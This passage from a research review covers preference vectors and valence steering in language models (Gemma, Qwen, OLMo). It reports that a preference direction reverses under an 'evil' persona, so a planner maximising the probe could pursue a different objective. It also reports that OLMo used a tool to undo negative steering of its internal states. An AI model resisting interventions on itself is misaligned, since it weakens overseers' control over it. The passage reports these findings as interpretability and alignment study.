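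Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other's. Gemma chose the first task about 1 per cent of the time at one end of the range of steering strengths shown, and about 99 per cent of the time at the other. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose that range after seeing the results, but this matters little for an effect this large.

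Other things besides the vector also determine the choice, though. Removing the vector from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99 per cent of choices unchanged. Other directions also predicted utilities on familiar topics, so Gemma may be able to use those instead. The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering Qwen in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks moved choices by only about 6 percentage points.

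### The same direction under another persona

Language models can play characters, and a character's preferences may be the reverse of the default assistant's. To see what happens to the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and inserted an answer that complied with each. They subtracted the probe's score for the harmless version from its score for the harmful one. They did the same for the text encoder, using its own probe.

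| Harmful minus harmless score | Default assistant | "Evil" persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The "evil" prompt describes a character who enjoys cruelty. With this prompt, the preference vector scores harmful answers higher than harmless ones, although the researchers fitted it only to the default assistant's choices. The encoder also receives the prompt, but the difference between its scores only shrinks. Another persona, which claims to have experiences, reduces the vector's difference without reversing it, so not every persona causes the reversal.

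The vector also helps predict choices across personas. The probe's predictions have a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, while the assistant's utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with them. A probe that predicted only what the assistant would like should do about as badly as the assistant's utilities. Across seven personas, including the assistant, a probe trained on one persona always predicted another persona's utilities better than the training persona's own utilities did.

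The best description of the vector therefore includes the context. If *h(x, c)* is the activation vector for task *x* under persona *c*, and *w* is the preference vector, then approximately

persona *c* prefers *x* to *y* if and only if *w* · *h(x, c)* > *w* · *h(y, c)*.

The same weights give a different ordering for each *c*. The direction encodes what the active persona favours, so the ordering of outcomes it preserves depends on context. Similarly, a probe's reading of a stone in the Othello network depended on whose turn it was.

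That makes it a poor way to state a fixed objective. Someone might fit the probe to the default assistant, treat its score as a measure of how good an outcome is, and have a planner maximise that score. If the context later shifted the persona, the planner would be maximising something else, even though the probe had not changed. Testing only the default persona could not reveal this.

It remains uncertain how general this is. The clean reversal for harmful requests occurred only in Gemma and only when the researchers applied the probe to an inserted answer. In Qwen, and in Gemma when they applied the probe to the request itself, the difference shrank towards zero without changing sign. When they trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it to be one, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the new utilities. A persona created by training may therefore use largely different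 directions.

### Hidden valence

In all these experiments, the options mean something the model could have learned about from text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, made the options meaningless. They told a model that it was visiting two zones with arbitrary names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and asked it to describe each one six times. They then asked which zone it would like to continue in.

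The experimenters attached a good or bad state to one of the zones by steering the model's activations along a direction. To find this direction, they averaged a model's activations over passages describing states such as contentment and relief, and subtracted the average for states such as dread and frustration. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary across neutral text. They call the result a valence vector, where valence means how good or bad a state is.

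Steering a model while it writes about a zone makes the description more cheerful or more gloomy, so the model's later choice could be a response to the wording alone. The main experiment therefore kept the words the same. A model first wrote all its descriptions without steering, then processed the same text again with steering only during the passages about one zone. This altered the stored keys and values, the intermediate results for each word that a transformer consults when it processes later words. The model then chose a zone with steering off.

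The measure of preference was

*m* = ln(probability of the steered zone) − ln(probability of the other zone),

and the effect of the hidden state was *m* with the altered store minus *m* with an unaltered one. In OLMo-2-32B, an open model, this effect rose steadily from negative to positive steering. Random directions had much smaller effects. Five of the seven models tested showed a robust effect. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did not, so a direction built from emotional passages had no dependable influence on choices in Gemma, the model in which a direction fitted to choices had almost complete control.

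Berg and Kaiser looked for the origin of the effect in OLMo, whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and still small after training on example answers. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation, a stage that makes preferred replies more probable than rejected ones. Yet the valence vectors from the different stages pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines close to 1. The base model already distinguished good states from bad ones, and later training connected that distinction to choice. A model that shows almost no preference between two states may therefore still represent the difference between them. The base model's response may also have been weak partly because it lacked practice at answering questions.

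The stored valence seems to be tied to the zone more than to the model. When the text described visits by someone called Maya, steering those passages shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had. Steering Maya's visits also changed the model's predictions for a third person who had never visited either zone.

In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove the steering. It did so on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and 7 per cent under steering in random directions. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than when no steering was imposed. The experiment covers one model and does not separate the effect of the hidden state from that of the words written under its influence. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies these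 states, and whether the effect extends from arbitrary zones to tasks or outcomes that matter.

### From a model's ordering to people's objectives

If a model reliably prefers one outcome to another, its activations for the two must differ. If they were identical, the model would pick each outcome equally often, averaged over the order of presentation. But two differently worded descriptions would probably have different activations even in an untrained network, and we can't tell from the preference which difference mattered. For example, a model that prefers an outcome where a patient recovers and hears the truth to one where neither happens may be responding only to the recovery.

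Indifference tells us even less. GPT-4o's neutral answers about countries are no evidence that it confuses Japan with Nigeria.

Getting several orderings from one model provides better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose as various American politicians would. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. To produce both the Sanders and Trump rankings, the model must preserve the differences between outcomes that each ranking depends on. Similarly, Gemma has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to reverse their order under the evil persona. As with recovery and honesty in the patient example, each additional ordering can require the model to distinguish between more outcomes.

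However, these are the orderings a model attributes to people, which may differ from the ones people have. Khan and colleagues prompted five models to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Optimising the prompts with examples reduced this ratio to 1.94. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the share of votes that each outcome received in a citizens' assembly. This raised its agreement with the majority on held-out questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But another language model played all the citizens, so the result doesn't show how well Llama could learn a real assembly's preferences.

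Wrong answers do not prove that the distinctions are missing either, since the model may represent them but use them badly. Researchers could test for them directly by collecting pairs of outcomes that a model is indifferent between but that differ in something people value, such as consent. They could then check whether a probe can recover that difference in new situations, and whether the model can use it when asked to choose on behalf of someone who cares about consent.
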